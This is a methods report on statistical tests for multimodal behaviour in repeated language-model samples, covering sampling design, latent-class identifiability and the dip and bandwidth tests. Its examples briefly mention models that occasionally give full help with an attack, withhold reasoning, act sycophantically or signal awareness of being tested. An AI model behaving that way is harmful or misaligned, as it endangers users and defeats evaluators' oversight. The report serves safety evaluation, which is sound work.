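# Statistical Methods for Detecting Multimodal Behaviour in Sampled Model Outputs

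## What it means for a model to have several modes of behaviour

A language model given the same prompt many times can respond differently each time. Often the responses differ only in wording, but sometimes they fall into a few distinct kinds. For example, a model may refuse a request in most samples and carry it out in the rest, with very few responses in between. Statisticians call a distribution with more than one peak multimodal. Such distributions are common outside computing: the waiting times between eruptions of certain geysers tend to be either short or long. In AI, "multimodal" also describes models that handle images or audio as well as text, but this report uses only the statistical meaning.

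The methods for detecting modes of behaviour come from general statistics: tests for multiple peaks, mixture models, latent class analysis, clustering, and tests for a difference between two sets of data. They are harder to apply to text because analysts must first turn each response into a number, and that step can create or destroy the pattern they are looking for. The system that serves the model can also produce a pattern that has little to do with the model.

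### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

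p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each word the model draws changes the conditions for all later draws, so a chance difference early on can lead to a completely different response. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat a response as one realisation of a random variable. To learn how the model behaves, they run the same prompt many times under fixed conditions and study the distribution of the results. Below, a "sample" means one complete response, or one complete agent run, drawn in this way.

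Two settings, temperature and top-p, alter the token probabilities before each draw. Temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely to 83% and lowers the least likely to 0.6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 43% and 12%. *LLMbench* (2026), a workbench for comparing models' texts, runs one prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2 to show the change. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales. With p at 0.9, it would keep the first three tokens in the example and discard the fourth. Both settings can change how often a kind of behaviour appears, as the section on artefacts explains.

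Repeated responses often differ even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. The response therefore depends partly on the load from other users, which no individual user can see or control.

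### Peaks, components, clusters, behavioural modes and internal states

Researchers use "mode" loosely for at least five things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

A peak is a local maximum of a distribution. Suppose a judge model, a language model used to grade responses, scores every sample for harmfulness from 0 to 10. If the scores cluster around 1 and 9, their distribution has two peaks. Scoring the same responses with a different rubric might produce only one peak, so the number of peaks depends on the rubric as well as the model.

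A component is one of the simpler distributions that a mixture model adds together. With two components the model has the form

f(x) = w f₁(x) + (1 − w) f₂(x)

where the mixing weight w is the share of samples attributed to f₁. Two components need not produce two peaks. An equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres lie more than two standard deviations apart. The heights of men and women are the stock example: two real groups, whose combined distribution has a single broad hump. Sometimes the components are known because somebody built them. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) describes a method that draws a system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) at random from a chosen set and then samples a response, so that the output is literally a mixture with one component per system prompt. With ordinary samples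 nobody knows the components beforehand, and a computer will fit two of them to data from a single lopsided population if asked to.

A cluster is a group that a clustering algorithm returns. Many algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, whatever the data look like. A report of "two clusters" therefore needs separate checks, which the section on free text describes.

A behavioural mode is a kind of response that recurs across samples, with few intermediate cases between it and the other kinds. Evaluators usually want to find modes in this sense. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study that gave models tasks resembling invented languages, contains tentative examples. Llama, Meta's model, sometimes repeated part of its instructions over and over, sometimes produced enormously long nested section numbers, and sometimes began the translation properly but failed to stop.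 The study also shows that cleaning the data can partly create an apparent mode. Some responses from Qwen, Alibaba's model, contained no clear answer, and the step that extracted the answers turned all of these responses into blanks, which looked like a single failure mode.

What counts as the same kind of response also depends on the question. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found no shared way of measuring variation in text. One researcher had collected stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar. These stories would be varied in a study of plots but hardly varied in a study of names. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sensibly conclude that the rule for grouping responses is part of the measurement, and that researchers should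 validate it like any other part.

An internal state is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token) that helps to determine its behaviour. Counting responses is not enough to establish that one exists. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a simple classifier on Llama's activations before it had generated any tokens, and the classifier predicted which side of a behavioural split the response would fall on with 87% accuracy. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%. Removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal size had no effect. These results are good evidence that the state helps to cause the behaviour, but they come from comparing different prompts. When one prompt is repeated, the activations before the first token are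 identical apart from rounding, so differences between samples must come from the tokens drawn. A refusal mode in 20% of samples may therefore reflect a state that forms a few words into the response, or it may result only from the words sampled in the first sentence, without any lasting state.

### Distinct modes, heavy tails and continua

Responses can vary a great deal without falling into modes. For example, 100 samples might be scored for harmfulness from 0 to 10. If 80 score about 1, 20 score about 9 and none falls between 3 and 7, an evaluator will count 20 harmful responses wherever in that gap they set the threshold. If instead most score about 1 and the rest thin out steadily towards 10, a threshold of 3 might give 15 harmful responses and a threshold of 7 only 2. Neither count is the size of a harmful mode, because the model has one dominant behaviour with a heavy tail.

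The natural measure of a tail is the probability of reaching a stated severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates this probability for two graded faults, overlong responses and degenerate repetition. It uses greedy decoding throughout, so the tail it measures reflects variation across prompts rather than across repeated samples of one prompt.

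In a continuum, responses spread across a range with no gap and no dominant behaviour. Medical answers, for example, might range from no caution at all to a page of warnings, with every amount in between about equally common. Dividing them into "cautious" and "incautious" can be convenient, but the evaluator chooses where the boundary falls. These shapes are hard to tell apart with little data. For example, three high scores among 100 samples could be a small second mode or the end of a tail. The section on planning covers how many samples are needed to tell which.

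### Where modes can arise

Modes can appear among samples of a single prompt, or among prompts, sessions or servers, or training runs, and each case calls for a different explanation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) separate the variation due to the model, the prompt and repeated sampling. They gave twelve models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, and drew 100 samples for each pairing of model and prompt. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 40.9% of the variance, the prompt for 36.4% and repetition of the same prompt for 10.6%; most of the remainder came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the prompt's share fell to 4.2% and repetition's rose to 33.7%. An evaluator can use these shares to decide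 at which level to look for modes, but a large share can come from either two separate kinds of response or a smooth spread.

Differences among sessions and servers are easy to miss because the user sees only a model's name. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of processors or their version can noticeably alter responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Faults can have larger effects. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded responses from Anthropic's Claude models. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three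 changes to that coding product in March and April 2026 each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, while the underlying model stayed the same. Responses collected across those weeks could have shown several modes that came from the product changes rather than the model.

Models trained in the same way can also fall into separate groups, because training starts from random numbers, set by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, imitated independent runs by scrambling the last layers of a small pretrained model and training it further, with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one group of models never learned the answer format and stayed near 0% correct, while the other reached at least 25%, the rate for guessing.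 The loss, a continuous measure of error, also split (p < 0.001 in a test for multiple peaks), so the split was not caused by scoring answers as right or wrong. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern with ten seeds at each of several model sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at 160 and at 410 million parameters. All these models are small by current standards. An evaluator with only one released model has the result of a single training run and cannot observe the split.

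Pooling data across levels, or across models, can produce artificial modes. Jalal-Kamali gave each of six models the same 100 prompts, which pressed for hidden reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of them, and the other five models never did so. The 600 responses together fall into two sharply separated kinds in a ratio of about one to five, but no single model produced a substantial mix of both.

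### Why the average failure rate is not enough

Consider two models and 100 prompts. Model A fails 10% of the time on every prompt. Model B always fails on ten of the prompts and never on the other 90. Both have a failure rate of 10%, and with one sample per prompt an evaluator could hardly tell them apart. With ten samples per prompt the difference is plain:

| Failures in ten samples | Model A, expected number of prompts | Model B, number of prompts |
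|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9 | 90 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 10 |

The top figure for model A follows from the chance of no failure in N samples, which is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1 and N = 10, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that model A fails on all ten samples for a given prompt is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

The two models differ in where their variance lies. If a failure is coded as 1 and any other response as 0, and pᵢ is the failure rate on prompt i, then the variance of a response picked at random from all prompts is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the variance of pᵢ across prompts. The total is 0.09 for both models, but all of it lies within prompts for model A and across prompts for model B. If a failure is a distinct kind of response, model A has two behavioural modes on every prompt, whereas model B has one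 mode on any given prompt and two only across the full set of prompts. Blocking ten prompts would therefore eliminate model B's failures but do almost nothing for model A, where a user who keeps retrying any prompt will get a failure within ten attempts about 65% of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between model A and model B. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B, with five samples per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same 7.5% failure rate, as in model A, about 1,840 prompts would have failed within five samples and practically all of them within 150. If each prompt either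 always or never failed, as in model B, about 427 would have failed in both runs. The failure rates therefore differ widely between prompts, and many are low but not zero. Some of the increase may be labelling error, since the automatic labels agreed with a human's on only 80% of 200 checked responses, and a prompt counts as failing if even one of its 150 responses is wrongly labelled unsafe.

Multimodal behaviour matters for safety because the less frequent behaviour can be the dangerous one. A model that refuses to help with an attack in 99 samples out of 100 and helps fully in the other will usually look safe to someone who reads a handful of responses, but it will help about 10,000 times in a million such requests. Its average harmfulness score would suggest that it is very slightly harmful, although each response is either a refusal or full help with an attack.

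An evaluator looking for multimodal behaviour first plans the samples, because no later analysis can separate the effects of prompts from those of servers if the design mixed them up. The evaluator then chooses a detection method that suits the data, which may be a single score, several coded features, free text, or two sets of outputs to compare. The next step is to check whether any mode found is an artefact of decoding, serving or scoring. If it is not, the evaluator can investigate where in the response the mode forms and whether an internal state produces it. Finally, the evaluator reports the size of each mode, the uncertainty about that size, and the conditions under which the mode appeared.

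## Planning the samples

### What counts as one unit

An evaluator first decides what to count as one independent observation, or unit. When the question is whether a single prompt produces several modes, the unit is one sample that starts from an empty context. Ten turns of one conversation don't count as ten units, because the model reads the earlier turns before writing the later ones. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore open a new client, with no previous context, for every run. They still list independence as an assumption, because outsiders cannot verify it through a company's closed interface.

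When the question is whether some prompts produce a behaviour and others do not, the prompt is the unit of analysis, and its samples are repeated measurements of it. Prompts can also share an origin. Ten paraphrases of one harmful request provide less evidence about harmful requests in general than ten unrelated harmful requests.

### Why one yes-or-no outcome per sample is not enough

Suppose an evaluator records only whether each sample complies with a request, and 30% do. A single process that complies 30% of the time fits this result. So does a mixture in which a quarter of the samples come from a latent class that complies 90% of the time and the rest from one that complies 10% of the time, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. More samples would measure the compliance rate more precisely, but they wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict exactly 30%.

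Coding several indicators per sample can distinguish the single process from the mixture. Suppose the evaluator also codes whether the response mentions being tested and whether it omits a warning, and each of the three indicators is positive in 30% of samples. In the single process, the indicators are independent. In the mixture, they are independent only within each class (local independence), and each is positive in 90% of samples from the smaller class and 10% from the larger one.

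| Positive indicators in a sample | Single process | Mixture of two classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| One | 44.1% | 18.9% |
| Two | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| All three | 2.7% | 18.3% |

The mixture produces more samples at both extremes and fewer in between, and a few hundred samples would show the difference clearly.

Two indicators would be enough to show that they are correlated, but not to identify the classes that cause the correlation. In the mixture above, any two indicators are both positive in 21% of samples, against 9% for the single process. A different mixture, with 40% of samples in a class with a rate of 72.4% and the rest in a class with a rate of 1.7%, also gives 30% for each indicator and 21% for both. Distinguishing these two mixtures requires a third indicator. All three are positive in 18.3% of samples under the first mixture and 15.2% under the second.

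Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values could have produced the observed frequencies. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, derive general conditions for latent classes from a theorem by Kruskal. A model with two classes and three yes-or-no indicators has seven unknowns: one mixing weight and six rates. The eight possible patterns of answers supply seven independent frequencies, and the theorem guarantees a unique solution, up to the order of the classes, for almost all parameter values. One exception that matters in practice is when an indicator has the same rate in both classes. It then doesn't help distinguish them, and the two remaining indicators are too few for a unique solution.

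Infinitely many solutions can fit even when there are fewer unknowns than independent frequencies. This happens with three classes and four indicators, which give 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies. Allman and colleagues show that five indicators are enough for three or four classes, again for almost all values. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) shows that 2k − 1 indicators for k classes guarantee a unique solution whenever every indicator has a different rate in every class.

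A similar rule applies when the prompt is the unit and the evaluator counts failures among its samples. If there are k kinds of prompt, each with its own failure rate, the counts follow a mixture of k binomial distributions. Each binomial distribution describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent samples with the same failure rate. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 proof that at least 2k − 1 trials per unit are necessary and sufficient to recover the rates. Two kinds of prompt therefore need three samples per prompt, and three kinds need five. With too few samples, fitting software may still return an answer. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives an example with two components and two trials per unit, where the likelihood, which measures how well each set of values fits the data, has a ridge of almost equally good solutions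 rather than distinct peaks.

Prompts of the same kind rarely have exactly the same failure rate, and allowing for this raises the minimum number of trials per unit. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, add one parameter for this variation to a two-component model. If the parameter's value is unknown, four trials per unit can leave two different solutions, but five are enough for a single solution for almost all values.

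All these results assume that local independence holds and that the evaluator knows the true frequencies and the number of classes. They give the minimum number of measurements per unit, but real data also require many units. Indicators should not imply one another, because a pair such as "refuses" and "gives no instructions" would agree even if there were no latent class. The section on mixture models explains how to fit the classes.

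### Questions asked in sequence

Evaluators sometimes obtain indicators by asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it suspected a test, considered the request harmful or would help again. If they ask these questions one after another in a single conversation, the model's later answers may agree with its earlier ones because the earlier ones are in its context, even if there is no hidden state.

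For example, suppose a model says yes to the first question at random 30% of the time. On each later question, it repeats its first answer with probability 60% and otherwise says yes with probability 30%, independently of everything else. The model still says yes to each question 30% of the time. It says yes to all three questions in 15.6% of samples and to none in 54.2%, close to the 18.3% and 54.7% for the two-class mixture above. A latent class analysis would find two classes, although nothing distinguished the samples before the first answer.

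Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context can make a model's answers much more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave several models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times, with the answer options worded differently each time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in all three runs to 11.7% of the items when it saw each item alone, and to 70% when its earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. When the temperature was varied instead of the wording, the figures were 40.8% without the earlier exchanges and 71.7% with them. Keeping the earlier exchanges did not make one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more consistent across temperatures.

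A model's earlier answers can also change what it does later. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes, then tested their behaviour in either the same conversation or a separate one. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was +0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty, measured by how models adjusted their stated confidence, it fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of +0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour, and advise using separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behaviour in deployment.

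However, fully separate sessions are unsuitable for finding modes within one prompt. If each question follows a fresh response to the original prompt, the model may refuse in one response and comply in the next, and the evaluator cannot tell which answers belong together. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the conversation at the end of one sample and asking each question in a separate continuation from that point, so that every question follows the same response and none follows another answer. A judge model's earlier codes can also influence its later ones when it codes several indicators in one reply, so it should code each indicator in a separate call.

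Even when each question is asked in a separate continuation, the answers can agree for two other reasons. First, all the questions follow the same visible text, so the answers may reflect that text. Second, similarly worded questions can prompt similar answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) raises the possibility that models answer related questionnaire items alike because they recognise the theme, without any underlying disposition. Evaluators can avoid the second problem by coding indicators directly from the response, such as whether it contains working code.

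### How many prompts, and how many samples of each

For an average failure rate, new prompts usually add more than new samples of the same prompts. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large population and K samples for each. If pᵢ is the failure rate on prompt i, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(p̂) = Var(pᵢ) / n + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nK)

where E denotes the average over prompts. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, raising K shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With 100 prompts and ten samples of each, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for model A from the previous section, which fails 10% of the time on every prompt. It is 3 points for model B, which always fails on a tenth of prompts. For model B, nine of the ten samples are wasted.

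The intraclass correlation ρ expresses the same idea as a single number, the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, k samples of one prompt are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent samples. The denominator is called the design effect. However large k is, one prompt is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent samples. The samples don't influence one another. They are correlated only in that a failure on one prompt makes another failure on that prompt more likely than a failure on a prompt chosen at random.

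Some measured values of ρ are high. Zhang and Martinez had each of seven models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Judging an answer against a reference is a different task from responding to a risky request, so an evaluator should use the same formula but measure ρ again for risky requests.

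Nested designs add further levels, such as samples within prompts and prompts within templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on 100 mathematics problems at a time. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across selections of problems was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2, and 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. For coding tasks grouped by software project, ρ was only about 0.03, and taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0. A small pilot can show whether grouping has a large or small effect. For the mathematics problems, Qiu predicted from 15 other questions that concentrating on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation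 by 3.49, and measured 3.52.

The between-prompt term matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the prompts tested. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For a fixed list of 100 prompts, one sample per prompt gives model B's exact failure rate.

Finding modes calls for more repetition than estimating an average. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends many questions, at least three phrasings of each and no repeated sampling of a phrasing, which suits an average score. With one sample per prompt, though, models A and B look the same. The cost of repetition can be small. Suppose a mode occurs on one prompt in ten, and in 10% of the samples of those prompts, so that its overall share is 1%. An evaluator who can afford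 300 samples has these chances of seeing it at least once:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Chance of seeing the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 3 | 93.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 91.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 63.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 10.0% |

Three to five samples per prompt are just enough to separate two kinds of prompt, and they reduce coverage only slightly. The evaluator can then draw several hundred new samples from the prompts that look interesting. The evaluator should use only the new samples to estimate the mode's share on those prompts, because the prompts were chosen for their early results, and some of those results were due to chance.

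### How many samples a rare mode needs

If a mode has share p, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for N gives the number needed to see the mode at least once with 95% probability:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A 95% chance of seeing a mode at least once requires 29 samples for a 10% mode, 299 for a 1% mode and 2,995 for a 0.1% mode. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten outputs per prompt. With ten samples, the chance of seeing a mode reaches 95% only if its share is at least 26%, and a 1% mode goes unseen about nine times out of ten.

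A single odd response does not establish a mode, since it could belong to the tail of another behaviour. The previous section left open the case of three high harmfulness scores among 100 samples. Suppose high means 8 to 10 on the ten-point scale. In a tail that thins out steadily, scores of 5 to 7 are at least as common as scores of 8 to 10, so each score of 5 or more has at most an even chance of being high. Three such scores then have up to a 12.5% chance of all being high, which is too large to rule out a tail. For five scores, the chance is at most about 3%. If the true share of high scores is 3%, about 300 new samples give a 95% chance of at least five. A few intermediate scores would raise the number needed, and other shapes of tail would require a different comparison.

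If the behaviour never appears in n samples, the same formula gives an upper limit on its share. The 95% limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 samples without the behaviour, a mode with a share of up to 1% is still compatible with the data. The section on estimation covers modes too rare to find by direct sampling.

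*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that the rule assumes independent trials. If the 300 clean samples consist of ten from each of 30 prompts and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the samples are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. The upper limit for the wider population of prompts is then roughly 5.5% instead of 1%. ρ has to be estimated from a pilot or earlier results, because data without any sightings have no variation to estimate it from.

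### Which conditions to cross

In a crossed design, every level of one condition occurs with every level of the others. If an evaluator tests one prompt wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, a difference in the outputs could come from the wording or from the server. Running both wordings on both days, in random order, separates the two effects. The main conditions to consider crossing are prompt wording, temperature, time of day and date, server or provider, and whether the session is new or continues an earlier conversation.

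Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, provides a formula for weighing these choices. In simplified form, for N items, V wordings and R repeats of each combination, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(repeat)/(NVR)

The third term covers wordings that affect some items more than others. Adding items does not reduce the second term, so an evaluation with one wording can look very precise even though its result depends on that wording. In safety ratings of 141 responses, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Three wordings and three judges, without repeats, were projected to cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only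 another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The repeats in that test were new ratings of the same responses, so the result does not show that new samples from the tested model are unnecessary. Messing advises running a small crossed pilot to find which conditions matter.

Sampling every combination of conditions at full size soon requires thousands of samples. Two wordings, two temperatures, two days and two kinds of session make 16 combinations, and 299 samples of each would total 4,784. The evaluator can use fewer by sampling one main combination heavily and the others lightly, which is enough to notice if a common mode grows or disappears. The evaluator should examine each combination separately before pooling them, since pooling can create artificial modes.

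### What to log

Conditions that the evaluator cannot control are still worth recording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists several that can change responses without notice. These include driver and software library updates and new model versions under an unchanged name, as well as the batching and hardware effects described in the previous section. OpenAI provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that help users track some of these changes. Evaluators who control the hardware can log it directly. With a closed service, the time of each request may be the only clue to a change of server or version.

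A useful log contains, for every sample:

- the full prompt, including system instructions and earlier turns
- the full response and the reason it ended
- the model version, temperature, top-p, seed and length limit
- the time, session, provider and any fingerprint returned
- errors, retries and blocked requests
- the judge model's version, instructions and raw output

Failed requests can bias the sample because they may not fail at random. If a provider's filter blocks the most harmful responses and the evaluator's program automatically retries, the harmful mode will appear smaller than it is, or not appear at all.

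### What to fix before looking at the data

An analyst with enough freedom can find groups in almost any set of responses. The evaluator should therefore write down, before looking at the responses, which prompts the conclusion will cover, the indicators and thresholds, the number of samples, the test, and how to treat unusable responses. Zhang and Martinez fixed their rule for choosing models before collecting data and pinned the exact version of each. About 6% of their judgements contained no readable verdict. They dropped these judgements, but also recalculated the combined error rate with all of them counted as positive and then with all counted as negative. The rate changed by at most 0.061.

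An evaluator who samples until a behaviour first appears, on the Nth sample, and reports its share as 1/N will overestimate that share on average. If the true share is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because the estimate is very large when the behaviour appears early. Fixing the number of samples beforehand avoids this bias.

If nobody knows beforehand what the modes might be, the evaluator can look for them in one set of samples and test for them in another. New samples of the same prompt are enough for conclusions about that prompt, but for conclusions about prompts in general, the two sets must not share sources. Qiu first split the mathematics templates at random within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions in the pilot also appeared, at another level, in the data meant for checking. Splitting by original question removed the overlap.

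## Testing one score for more than one peak

The simplest data for finding modes consist of one number per sample, such as a harmfulness score, the length of the response or a classifier's estimate of the probability that the model complied. The evaluator wants to know whether the distribution of these numbers has more than one peak.

### Plots, bandwidths and scales

A plot is the natural first step, but its settings can create or remove peaks. In a histogram, the setting is the width of the bins. A smoother alternative, the kernel density estimate, places a small bell curve K on every score xᵢ and adds the curves up:

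f̂(x) = (1/Nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The bandwidth h is the width of each bell curve. A very small bandwidth turns every distinct score into a peak, and a very large one merges them all. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) illustrates the problem with the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, printed on an unknown number of paper types. A histogram with wide bins shows two peaks. One common automatic rule for choosing the bandwidth also gives two, but another gives nine. Both rules are designed to make the curve accurate overall, which does not guarantee the right number of peaks. It is safer to draw the curve at many bandwidths and see which peaks persist.

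The number of peaks also depends on the scale used for the score. Suppose a classifier's log-odds of compliance form a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Converted to probabilities, the same scores have two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before looking at the data and state it with the result.

### The dip test

The cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of samples that score x or less. If the distribution has one peak, F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes it steepen again. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far the data depart from the one-peak shape:

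dip = min_G max_x |F_N(x) − G(x)|

Here F_N is the cumulative distribution of the N scores, and G can be any single-peaked distribution.

In the earlier example of 100 samples, 80 score about 1 for harmfulness and 20 about 9. If the first group is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the second between 8 and 10, F_N rises to 0.8 at a score of 2, stays flat until 8 and rises to 1 at 10. The closest single-peaked curve crosses the gap in a straight line, passing through 0.725 at a score of 2, 0.875 at 8 and 0.925 at 10. It differs from F_N by 0.075 at each of these points, so the dip is 0.075.

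The null hypothesis is that the distribution has one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan compute the p-value, the chance of a dip at least this large under the null, by comparing the data's dip with those of samples from a uniform (flat) distribution. In large samples, this is the single-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance. The 5% threshold is roughly 0.5/√N, or 0.05 for 100 samples, so the dip in the example is significant. *Z-Dip* (2025) rescales the dip so that one threshold works for every sample size, but its decisions closely match the original test's, so it should share the same weaknesses.

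The test's main weakness is low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a second peak that exists. Real scores are rarely flat, so the comparison with a uniform distribution is too strict. Cheng and Hall (1998), in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, note that the true false-alarm rate falls toward zero as the sample grows, whatever rate the analyst chose. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tried the test on ten single-peaked distributions with 1,000 observations each. At a nominal rate of 10%, it gave false alarms at most 0.2% of the time. The documentation for the R package diptest, Maechler's *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, includes an example where the result is usually not significant even though the data come from two groups of 50 whose centres are three standard deviations apart.

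The dip test is particularly poor at finding rare modes. Apart from sampling noise, a small second group cannot produce a dip larger than about half its share of the samples. A 5% mode therefore needs at least about 400 samples to reach the threshold, and a 1% mode about 10,000, however far it is from the rest.

The p-value is also easy to misread. A p-value of 0.313 means that about 31% of samples from a uniform distribution would have a dip at least as large as the one observed. It does not give the probability of two peaks. *On Bactrian glitch-size distributions* (2025), a paper on sudden changes in a pulsar's spin, makes this mistake when it reports a p-value of 0.313 and concludes that the distribution is "roughly 70 percent likely to be bimodal".

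### The bandwidth test

Silverman (1981), in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, turns the choice of bandwidth into a test. The critical bandwidth is the smallest one at which the density estimate has at most k peaks. The null hypothesis is that the true distribution has at most k peaks, and a large critical bandwidth is evidence against it. The test uses a Gaussian kernel because the number of peaks then never rises as the bandwidth grows. For k = 1, it has four steps:

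1. Find the critical bandwidth for the data.
2. Draw many new samples of size N from the density estimate at that bandwidth, rescaled to have the same variance as the data.
3. Smooth each new sample with the same bandwidth and count its peaks.
4. Take the share of new samples with more than one peak as the p-value.

In the harmfulness example, the second peak disappears only at a bandwidth of about 2.6 points. If the second group shrank from 20% of samples to 5%, the critical bandwidth would fall only to about 2.2, whereas the dip would fall from 0.075 to 0.019. The bandwidth test is much better suited than the dip test to small, distant modes. However, a stray value can look like a mode, because smoothing away the peak from a single score of 9 in a sample of 100 responses would still take a bandwidth of about 2.

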